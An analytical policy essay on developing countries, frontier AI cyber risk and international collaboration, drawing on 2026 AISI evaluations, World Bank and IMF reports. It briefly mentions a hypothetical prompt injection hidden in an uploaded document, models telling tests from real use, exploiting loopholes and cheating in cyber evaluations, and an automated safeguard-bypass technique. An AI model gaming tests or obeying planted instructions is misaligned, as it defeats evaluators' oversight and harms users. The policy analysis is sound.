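# How developing countries can keep pace with frontier AI safety and security by working with advanced countries and companies

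## The argument for collaboration and the terms it uses

Developing countries mostly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) built by foreign companies. A few firms, most of them in the United States and China, make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The *World Development Report 2026* (World Bank, 2026) links this concentration to a risk of dependence, since a small number of companies also control the chips and data centres behind the models. Malicious actors and state-associated groups have also used AI tools to help with cyberattacks, according to company analyses cited in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from over 100 experts. A government with few specialists therefore has to protect ministries, banks and hospitals against a technology that it did not build and can seldom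 study.

Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice president for digital and AI, told a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that to keep up, the governments of developing countries had to work closely with advanced countries and companies and learn from them. "It is the only way," he said. Kim's remit includes cybersecurity in developing countries, according to the World Bank's *Sangbu Kim* profile, and he earlier developed national technology plans in the office of South Korea's president. His remarks come from Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), a machine-generated transcript with some obvious errors, such as "sphere" where Kim clearly meant "spear".

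### From unseen threats to "the only way"

Kim first discussed the difficulty of foreseeing threats. He said countries ought to build protection into their AI systems from the first design, but "nobody can really expect a new type of new threat", and countries with little capacity have the hardest time predicting the next one. Suppose a tax office puts a chatbot on its website. Its engineers can guard against stolen passwords because they have dealt with them before, but if nobody in the office knows that a taxpayer can upload a document with hidden instructions for the chatbot, the contract won't include a safeguard against that.

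Kim's argument depends on the claim that people who build frontier systems, and deliberately attack them, meet new threats before others do. Taken literally, his "nobody" would include the frontier companies, and there would be nothing to learn from them. He pointed to partnerships with a large technology company that runs red teams, which attack the company's own systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before others do. These teams use AI in their attacks, and Kim argued that developing countries can learn from such exercises how to prevent future AI attacks.

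There is some evidence that companies building frontier models learn of dangers earlier than governments that wait for a model's release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But they also found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so companies could still miss dangerous capabilities.

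Kim then told an East Asian story about two merchants, one selling a spear that can pierce any shield and the other a shield that no spear can pierce. He compared AI to both, because attackers can use it to break into almost anything and defenders can use it to build stronger protection. Dawn's *AI, geopolitics and online fraud reshaping cyber risk landscape* (2026) reports that the World Economic Forum took a similar view in January 2026. Kim admitted that he did not know how well AI would come to protect against the largest attacks, and his conclusion depends on that uncertainty. If defence were sure to win, a country could wait and buy the finished product, and if attack were sure to win, lessons from a company would be of little use. Because nobody knows which will win, it makes sense for a country to stay close to the people who will find out first.

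However, the last step has a gap. Even if a company learns of a threat before anyone else, a country may not have to work closely with that company to hear of it. A published report or a software update may convey the knowledge with less effort. Kim also did not explain why a company, or the government of a competing country, would share what it knows.

### The terms

The term "frontier AI" covers different models over time. The newest model behind a paid chatbot, which can translate a letter, check a contract and write a program, may count as frontier AI this year but not next year.

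AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system's own behaviour or from its misuse. It is a safety problem if the chatbot tells a widow that she owes twice the correct sum, or if a swindler uses AI to write a thousand convincing fake letters from the tax office. AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, and protecting other systems from attacks made with AI. The hidden instructions in the uploaded document are a security problem, and so is a thief who uses AI to find a way into the payroll. The two overlap, and writers separate them differently. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, count bias and labour market disruption under safety, and limit security to protecting the integrity of the models.

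An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, the office asks the chatbot the same two hundred tax questions in each national language and counts the correct answers. A red team looks for failures without following a fixed list of questions.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a patch is an update that removes it. A patch protects only those who install it, so a warning from abroad does little for an office where nobody can act on it. When an attack succeeds, a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) receives the report and coordinates the response. For example, staff who find all their files locked would call the CSIRT, which can then warn other ministries that run the same software.

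An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Parameters are the numbers that a model acquires in training and uses to compute its answers. With its own copy, and computers strong enough to run it, the tax office can test the model in private and keep using it if the developer leaves the market or refuses to serve it. However, the supply of open models may be shrinking. The World Bank's development report charts a steady fall since 2020 in the share of newly released "notable" models that are open.

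### A weaker and a stronger claim

Kim's phrase can be read as a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that a developing country will fall behind without help from advanced countries and companies, whatever else it does. The stronger claim is that only collaboration will work, so domestic agencies, regional pooling, open-weight models and bargaining over market access add too little to matter, and a government should put its effort into partnerships.

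The weaker claim would gain support if partners heard early about threats and remedies that outsiders could not have discovered in time. It would be good evidence, for example, if a ministry with a partner had a patch in March and a similar ministry without a partner suffered a break-in through the same flaw in April. A country that kept pace using only public material would be evidence against the claim, and a fair amount of such material exists. Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that develops common policy standards, told the panel that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted detailed reports on how they manage AI risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025. Such documents help regulators understand how a company handles risk, but they do not replace a warning about a flaw that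 attackers are about to use.

The stronger claim, that collaboration is the only way, needs much more evidence. Its defenders would have to show that countries seriously tried the alternatives and failed because they lacked a foreign partner. A single country that protected itself well through its own agency, or through a regional network without frontier partners, would refute the claim. If countries with partners fared no better than their neighbours, the claim could still be true, because the only way may also work badly, but it would be poor advice.

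Kim gave the panel neither sort of evidence. He described the red-teaming partnership without naming a country, a company or a result. He also has some reason to think well of such arrangements, since he is a vice president of the Bank, which helps countries enter them. Even he does not seem to hold the stronger claim without qualification. When the moderator asked at the end what to prioritize over the next year or two, he said that AI safety was short of investment and that money should go into protecting systems from the design stage. A country has to do much of that work, or at least pay for it, at home.

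Wiaterek and colleagues reach a position close to the weaker claim, but for different reasons. They expect the risks to fall hardest on states with fewer resources to absorb a shock, and they want those states both to build domestic capacity and to take part in international governance. They argue that foreign technology can fail outright when it ignores local conditions, and cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. A nuclear plant is only loosely comparable to a chatbot, but the concern about local conditions still applies, because a company's red team may never try an attack in Wolof or Mandinka.

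### Where the other panellists differed

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, accepted much of Kim's premise. She said that small states use technology that originates elsewhere and do not always get to set the rules, but she denied that this leaves them without agency. She gave an example from aviation. An Airbus A380 creates such a blast on the runway that the next aircraft has to keep a greater distance. Deciding that distance takes research, tests and simulations, including for a tropical thunderstorm, and airlines run into difficulty if every country picks a different one. Singapore does not build the A380 but still has its own safety work to do on it. The example weakens the claim that small states have no agency, though perhaps less for a poor country than for Singapore, an advanced economy that can pay for the simulations.

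The Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo saw enforcement as the weak point, saying that even the best standards, regulations and laws are strong only on paper without an agency to enforce them. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, set up an AI Safety Network in 2025 under Malaysia's chairmanship, and Gobind wanted each member country to strengthen itself at home first and then learn from its neighbours. He gives the leading part to domestic institutions, whereas Kim gives it to foreign partners. The World Bank later took a view similar to Gobind's in its development report, which calls for strong enforcement capacity so that rules provide safeguards in practice. If Gobind is right, a partnership with a frontier company does little for a country that has no institution to use what it learns.

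Eileen Donahoe, a former US special envoy for digital freedom who moderated the panel, was more interested in power than in knowledge. She argued that middle powers and developing countries could shape the behaviour of AI developers through pooled resources, market leverage, normative influence and new forms of regulation. She had asked Kim how the Bank could help poorer countries become "active shapers" of safety requirements, and he had replied mostly with ways for them to learn. Kim's emphasis on learning is compatible with Donahoe's account of developing countries as customers who can set conditions together, and such bargaining may even be what persuades a company to teach them.

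Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, was less worried about how countries deploy AI than about the race among leading companies to build systems smarter than people. He wanted the companies to slow down and more people to know what their leaders know. He thought the rest of the world, with more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, could force a slowdown. Learning defence from those same companies would not address the danger created by their race. Cormann favoured shared reporting of AI failures, which could in time grow into an international incident response centre, but he would not name a single measure that would make everyone safe.

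### How unlike one another developing countries are

How far Kim's argument holds also depends on the country. The World Bank sorts 218 economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per person. That is a country's total income divided by its population, in US dollars, with a method that smooths out short swings in exchange rates. The World Bank's *FY27 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2026) sets these limits from 1 July 2026:

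| Income group | GNI per person in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High | More than $14,375 |

"Developing country" here means any economy below the high-income line, so the category's upper income limit is about twelve times that of the low-income group. Income group is also a weak indicator of a state's ability to defend itself. Togo left the low-income group in July 2026, and the deciding factor, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), was a new census that cut its population estimate by 11.7%. This raised Togo's estimated income per person without improving its capacity to respond to a cyberattack.

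India and The Gambia are both developing countries. India has one of the world's largest economies but remains in the lower-middle-income group because its income is spread over more than 1.4 billion people, according to Business Today's *World Bank rankings* (2026). AI companies want those people as users. *From Divide to Delivery*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that major companies are offering hundreds of millions of Indians free access to premium tools. A company that refused to show Indian officials its safety tests would be putting a very large market at risk, so India can use the leverage Donahoe describes on its own.

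ASPNR's *World Bank Low-Income and Lower-Middle-Income Countries (FY2026)* lists The Gambia, which has fewer than three million people, as a low-income economy. Down To Earth's *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access* (2026) reports that only 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, against 94% in high-income ones. AI companies lose little by ignoring such a small market, and The Gambia can hardly bargain except alongside other countries. It probably needs outside help more than India does and has less to offer in return, so the weaker claim is most plausible for the countries that will find it hardest to get partners. Diplomacy can partly make up for this. Rwanda, another low-income economy, hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in 2025 and nominated a member of the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues.

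## Estimating what falling behind would cost

A partnership with a foreign company or government takes staff time, money and sometimes concessions. Before seeking one, an official needs some idea of what the country loses by learning of new threats late. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the official could start by counting the months in which attackers can use a new AI capability against systems the country has not yet protected.

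### A formula for exposed time

Suppose a frontier company trains a model that finds flaws in widely used software which earlier tools missed. The count starts on the day the company has the model. L is the number of months until attackers hold the same capability. A is the number of months until the country's defenders, or the suppliers who maintain their software, hold it. P is the number of months they then need to patch the flaws. The defenders finish after A + P months and the attackers can begin after L months, so:

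Exposed time = A + P − L, or zero if that is negative.

With L = 6, A = 2 and P = 3, the defenders finish in month five, a month before the attackers can begin, so the exposed time is zero. With the same L but A = 5 and P = 6, the defenders finish in month eleven and the exposed time is five months. These inputs and those in the table are illustrative. The table shows what happens when attackers catch up sooner.

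| Country | L = 6 | L = 4 | L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access, quick patching (A = 2, P = 3) | 0 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Late access, slow patching (A = 5, P = 6) | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| Immediate access, slow patching (A = 0, P = 6) | 0 months | 2 months | 6 months |

The bottom row shows the most that Kim's kind of collaboration could achieve in a country that changes nothing at home. Working closely with a frontier company can shorten A, perhaps to zero, but P depends mostly on whether local staff know which software they run and can update it. A month off A is worth as much as a month off P, so an official can start with whichever is cheaper to shorten.

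It is better to do this calculation for each important system than once for the whole country. The payroll may run on a product that updates itself, while the land registry runs on a program whose supplier went bankrupt years ago. The registry will never get a patch, so P has no end, and the government has to replace the program or disconnect it from the internet.

### What the strongest models did in tests

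In the formula, attackers either have a capability or lack it. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, sometimes before their release, show a more gradual change. Its best-known cyber test of 2026, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

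In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished a separate simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the April version had failed to complete, an improvement that an official watching only for new model names would have missed.

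AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. The figures for the newest models are uncertain because AISI's test set has only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and these models completed nearly all of them.

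The Last Ones simulation has no human defenders and does not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. This finding is less worrying for a large bank with a security team on duty at night than for a district hospital with one technician, whose network may be more like the simulation. AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes any single score harder to interpret.

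A harder test followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the target. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

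These results also have limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error let them reach internal servers that should have been inaccessible at the start. The network had no security team, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

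Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. If a well-funded institute with early access to the models can be wrong by that much, a ministry should not expect its own estimate to last long. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

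### How soon attackers catch up

L depends partly on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, because anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's supervision. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4–7 months for two leading models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

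The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. On short tasks that each test a single skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a non-frontier closed model seven months older, so seven months may understate its lag on long attacks. AISI has few such simulations, so it treats the network comparison as weaker evidence. It also cautions that the lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

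Newer figures give a similar range. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. Its average is close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about five months before it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that a later model, GLM-5.3, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. An official could reasonably do the calculation twice, with L = 4 and L = 7.

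How reliable a model must be before attackers count as "holding" the capability is a matter of judgement. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Repeated attempts may also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On a monitored network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who would then stop the attacker before the tenth attempt.

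Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the capability AISI saw in December. That would be one to thirteen months after AISI published its results, a range too wide to plan around. A country that needs six months to patch its systems can't wait to find out how soon the models will catch up.

### Why L can be close to zero

All these estimates assume that attackers wait for an open-weight model, but they may not need to. When a company sells access to a closed model, a criminal can open an account on the same day as a hospital, and only the company's safeguards and monitoring can prevent misuse. By August 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack in tests. If an attacker gets past the safeguards immediately, L is zero and the exposed time is A + P. The country with early access and quick patching, which had no exposure at L = 6, would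 then be exposed for five months.

Safeguards may not always hold. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after such an attack. These reports do not show which models the attackers used, or whether the attacks would have failed without AI.

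Sceptics can fairly reply that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* discusses this argument. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that safeguards slow attackers down, or that attackers are slow to use new tools. But this evidence covers only the first couple of months, and victims do not always discover a break-in quickly.

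L probably differs between attackers. A foreign intelligence service has the resources to keep trying to get around a company's safeguards, while a small gang that loses its account may give up until a good open-weight model appears. It seems prudent to set L at zero for a system that a hostile state would want to enter, such as the foreign ministry's email, but four to seven months may be realistic for a municipal parking website.

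A company can also lengthen L by withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. The delay helps a country only if its defenders or suppliers are among those organisations or receive their patches. For a country outside the programme, both A and L grow, so the exposed time may not change.

### How prepared countries are

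There is much less evidence on A and P in developing countries. The World Bank's *Resilient, secure and trusted* reports that only 20% of low-income countries had a fully functional incident response team (CSIRT) in 2025. In the other 80%, a warning from a foreign company may not reach anyone responsible for passing it on, which would lengthen A. Ministries may also have nobody to help them apply the fix, which would lengthen P.

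Where teams exist, they can do useful work. The World Bank (2025) supported a government CSIRT in Bangladesh from 2016 to 2020, and says the team has since resolved 70% of reported incidents within two hours. In 2021 it also trained over 1,800 civil servants. Ghana's national CSIRT grew from three civil servants and later became part of the country's Cyber Security Authority. Togo split the set-up costs of its team with a Polish company, according to World Bank slides from 2026. All these accounts come from the Bank, which supported the projects in Ghana and Bangladesh. The two-hour figure also excludes unreported incidents and doesn't measure how long ministries take to install a patch.

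A government can measure that itself. For three serious flaws from the past year, it could record when the supplier published each fix, when the warning reached the country, and when each ministry installed the update. The gap between the first two dates gives a rough estimate of A, and the gap between the last two gives P. The slowest ministries matter more than the average, because an attacker who gets into one may be able to reach the others through a shared network. If a ministry cannot say when it installed the update, it probably lacks a software inventory, and building one is the first step.

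Recent evidence suggests that P has to be very short. In an October article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report that in more than 70% of cases so far that year, software providers had almost no time to patch a flaw before attackers exploited it. That share has more than doubled since 2021, when providers typically had close to 300 days. These figures cover only the time providers had. A ministry that uses the software has to wait for the provider's patch and then install it.

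The fix itself can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Anyone with that much money could do the same, so L for such a flaw can be close to zero even if attackers use only open-weight models. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours, a standard that a government with a P of months is very far from meeting.

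### When many systems fail together

The estimate so far treats each system separately. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) argues that the greater danger to an economy is correlated failure, where one weakness disables many institutions at once. Banks and payment companies share software, cloud services and networks. Advanced AI makes it quicker and cheaper to find flaws, so attackers are more likely to discover the same weakness in many places at the same time. They can also find and exploit a flaw faster than institutions can repair it, which leaves all the institutions that share it vulnerable.

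Banks that share a system are more likely to fail at the same time. If five banks each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that all five happen in the same year is about 1 in 3.2 million. If the banks all use one payment platform, and attackers have a 5% chance of breaking into it that year, the chance that all five fail together is 1 in 20. The average number of bank breaches per year is the same in both cases, but customers can usually still pay through another bank when breaches are independent, whereas nobody can pay when the shared platform fails.

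The IMF thinks that such an event could cause funding shortages, raise doubts about whether banks are solvent and force asset sales at low prices. It also expects reliance on a few platforms and cloud providers to make any single weakness more damaging, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026). Even without advanced AI, a single piece of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, spread across several countries in 2017 and cost businesses an estimated $10 billion, according to the World Bank's *Building cyber resilience at national scale*.

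The IMF is more cautious about developing economies, saying they "may be disproportionately exposed" because they often have fewer resources and attackers may target regions with weaker defences. The formula supports this, since the same flaw in the same operating system stays open longer in a country with a longer P. But this is an argument about incentives, and attackers also have an incentive to go where the money and secrets are, as the victims reported in late 2026 included rich governments.

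Recovery is another concern. In their October article, Vamvakidis and Wu write that recent global shocks have reduced the buffers of emerging and developing economies, and that governments in general have less room to support their economies after a shock. A finance ministry that has already borrowed heavily may be unable to rescue a bank whose systems have been down for two weeks. The same attack would then cost a poor country more than a rich one, even if both were equally likely to be attacked.

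According to the IMF's May article, the strongest models are not yet widely available and specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, but both protections are likely to erode quickly. The second has never helped much outside finance, because ministries mostly run the ordinary operating systems and browsers in which Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws.

An official can estimate the expected cost of falling behind by multiplying the months of exposure by the monthly chance of a successful attack and the loss from one attack. With five months of exposure, a 2% monthly chance and a loss of $10 million, the expected cost is about $1 million. These inputs are again illustrative, and the monthly chance is the hardest to know. Officials should also consider the worst case alongside the expected cost. Costa Rica's losses from the 2022 ransomware attack came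 to as much as 2.4% of GDP, and a treasury that could absorb $1 million a year might not be able to cover the losses from one such attack without help.

### Fraud does not wait for a new capability

The formula is less useful for fraud. A scammer does not need a frontier model to write a convincing fake letter from the tax office, so L is already zero, and a software patch cannot stop a person from being deceived. Instead of P, an official could measure how many hours it takes to take down a fake website and warn the public.

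The World Bank reports that criminals use generative AI to mass-produce imitation government websites that trick citizens into giving away passwords and personal data. It also cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that consumers worldwide lost more than $1 trillion to scams in 2024. That total covers every kind of scam in rich and poor countries, with or without AI, so it can't serve as an estimate of AI-enabled fraud in Africa or South Asia. A government that wants its own figure could ask banks and mobile money companies to record how each fraud began and how much the customer lost, and have the CSIRT count imitation websites. Even then, it will often be impossible to tell whether the criminal used AI.

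The indirect cost may be larger than the stolen money. According to the Bank, when people stop trusting a digital ID or payment service, they go back to cash and paper, and the country loses much of the return on what it spent. Some remedies need only a modest partnership. In 2024 Viet Nam and Google introduced a badge that marks official government apps in Google's app store to help citizens tell them from imitations, though it doesn't protect people from false text messages.

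### Do less digitised states have less to lose?

One objection is that attackers have fewer targets in poor countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, and the World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) counts 2.9 billion people, mostly in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, who lack a digital ID for online transactions. Only 8% of lower-middle-income countries have fast, inclusive payment systems. Ransomware can't lock a clinic's paper records, and a district office that still has paper forms can keep working when its computers fail.

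A country where most citizens are offline has fewer targets for attackers, which is a good reason not to copy an estimate from a richer country. But a single attack can still do a lot of damage. The treasury, the central bank and the largest mobile money company may all run on computers, and a small state may have only one of each. If attackers stop the treasury from paying salaries, even teachers who have never used the internet will go unpaid.

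The protection is also temporary, because governments are digitising. The Bank's programme helps over 80 countries build systems such as digital ID and payments. A country buying its first digital ID system has one advantage, since it can write security requirements into the contract. The Bank recommends that governments require a minimum period of security updates and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. Without such terms, the supplier may have no duty to provide a patch years later.

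### Would ordinary hygiene be enough?

A more serious objection is that most break-ins have little to do with frontier AI. The World Bank says that most incidents affecting digital public infrastructure exploit common, well-known vulnerabilities and don't require sophisticated hacking. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organizations to install updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep good logs. Haigh acknowledged in December that none of his recommendations was new. A ministry that still uses its router's default password won't gain much from learning about the latest model.

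This is strong evidence against the claim that collaboration is the only way to keep up. A country can inventory its systems, install updates, turn on multi-factor authentication and test its backups without a frontier partner, although it may need money and training. For a government that is slow to patch, these steps will probably reduce exposure more cheaply than early access to a model. They also remove flaws that attackers already use, which helps regardless of what AI companies do next.

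But hygiene cannot prevent every attack, as the IMF's October figures show. If attackers exploit a flaw before the supplier has written a patch, even a ministry that installs every update on the day it appears will be vulnerable for a while. This is compatible with the Bank's statement about old weaknesses. The IMF's figure measures how early attackers first exploit a flaw, but they can keep using it for years against anyone who has not installed the patch.

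The Zero Energy result supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because the simulated network had stronger controls than many real ones but no security team and no updates released after August. Good security practices would still have helped against weaker attackers. When a flaw has no patch, an early warning helps by letting staff disconnect the system or watch it closely until the fix arrives. This requires someone who already knows about the flaw to warn the ministry, and someone there to receive the warning.

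## Deciding what a state must be able to do itself

A frontier company can warn a government about a software flaw, but it has neither the access nor the authority to respond on the government's behalf. Suppose a warning about an unpatched flaw reaches a finance ministry on a Friday evening, four days before it pays the country's teachers. Someone in government has to know that the payroll runs on the affected software, and decide whether to disconnect it over the weekend or leave it running and watch it closely. When the supplier publishes a patch, someone has to test it on a copy of the system before installing it. If the supplier refuses to help because its contract has expired, a government lawyer has to work out whether the state can compel it to.

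Officials need similar judgement to assess offers of help. A company may offer the ministry a free AI security tool in return for copies of the ministry's network logs, which would show an outsider how the network is laid out. An official who can't assess the offer may accept a bad one or turn down a good one, and may never discover the mistake. A government can therefore follow Kim's advice to learn from the countries and companies at the frontier only if it already employs someone able to do so.

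### What a state can share or buy

A small state cannot do everything with its own staff, so it has to choose which tasks to keep. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) offers finance ministries a test. A government should fund a capability at home if the bargaining power it creates, in pursuit of a defined national goal, is worth more than the next-best use of the money. Otherwise it should pool the capability with neighbours or buy it on terms that let the government leave. The test works well for data centres and national AI models but less well for patching software, which is necessary even though it gives a ministry no bargaining power. For safety and security work, a more useful test is whether an outsider could do the task in time, with the access and legal power it requires.

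Tracking what new models can do is the easiest function to share, because most of the findings are the same for every country. Several governments could pay one analyst to read the test reports and write a common digest. But that analyst can't connect the findings to each state's systems. For example, the analyst may report that models can now find flaws in a particular browser, but only someone with a ministry's software inventory can add that 400 district offices still use an old version.

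Incident response is harder to share. Keeping one person watching a network around the clock takes at least five staff, allowing for leave and illness. A state can buy night monitoring from a company and hire forensic specialists after a serious attack. It can also get outside help to set up its own team, as Togo did. However, contractors see a great deal of confidential material, and if an attack hits software that many of their clients use, those clients will all need help at once. The state should keep the decision to disconnect a system, because a contractor abroad has no standing to weigh, for example, a day without customs revenue against the risk that the attacker reaches the treasury.

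Procurement checks settle who can see the data, how long the supplier will provide updates and what happens when the system fails. Governments can share a model contract, and consultants can go through it with the supplier. But Christoph warns that a buyer can later end up tied to the supplier if nobody outside the supplier's staff knows how to operate the system. And if a consultant wrote the requirements, nobody in the ministry may remember why a clause is there when the supplier asks to drop it. So at least one official should follow each large purchase from the first draft to the first renewal.

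Basic evaluation means finding out how a system behaves in the setting where officials will use it. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Dias treats it as part of "assurance", which means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. She interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. She distinguishes substantive evaluations, which examine the system itself or its effects on people, from procedural ones, which check whether an organisation has followed certain steps, such as those in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Where substantive tests are too difficult, Dias suggests relying on organisational practices and professional expertise as a baseline.

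Procedural checks are easier to outsource, because a state can accept a certificate from a foreign auditor. But the certificate only covers how the supplier works, and a well-run supplier can still sell a chatbot that gives people wrong answers in their own language. For substantive tests of the product itself, Dias expects many governments to depend on private firms, universities and civil society groups, with the state supporting and overseeing them. Overseeing a test takes less skill than running one, but an official who has never tested a model may not notice that the contractor chose easy questions. Staff can practise with free software that automates parts of the work, such as AISI's Inspect, Anthropic's Petri and Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and they can learn from joint testing exercises with other governments. Some small states want to go further, and Omelo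 reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has launched an AI standards centre that aims to reduce dependence on external assessments.

### Legal authority

A state can't buy legal authority, but it can get help writing the rules. iAfrica's *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy* reports that Britain is paying for the drafting of Kenya's first national policy on AI and emerging technologies, and offers expertise where needed. The drafting committee aimed to finish by June 2026. The ministry later told parliament that the draft would reach the Cabinet by December and that work on an AI bill would start in January 2027, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*.

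Kenya could not use foreign money to settle who would enforce its AI rules. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* describes a separate bill by Senator Karen Nyamu that would create an AI commissioner, while the ministry's draft policy proposes its own structures. The data protection office has also drafted guidance on how its existing law applies to AI. A foreign company that finds a serious flaw in a Kenyan system might not know which of the three to contact.

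The data protection office's approach is probably the quickest, and it matches the World Bank's advice. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the *World Development Report 2026*, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that governments should begin with voluntary standards. Where those fall short, he said, governments should use existing laws before rushing into broad AI laws, because regulators have limited capacity and the technology moves quickly. A government that follows this advice mainly needs a lawyer who knows what the consumer, procurement and data protection laws already allow.

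Existing laws can also hinder safety testing. To assess AI safety without breaking data protection rules, the Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use a costly method that keeps data on local devices, along with blockchain encryption. Dias argues that removing people's identities from the data could have protected them equally well for a fraction of the cost. The lawyer should therefore look for rules that block legitimate tests as well as powers to demand information.

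Those powers may be hard to use against a foreign company. The EU's AI Act, which requires some developers to hand over documentation, drew threats of tariffs. Dias expects that developing countries with similar laws could face comparable pressure, which few could withstand, especially if they depend on aid. A small state may find it easier to write the same duties into its contracts, because a supplier that wants the sale has a reason to accept them.

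### Where to put the people

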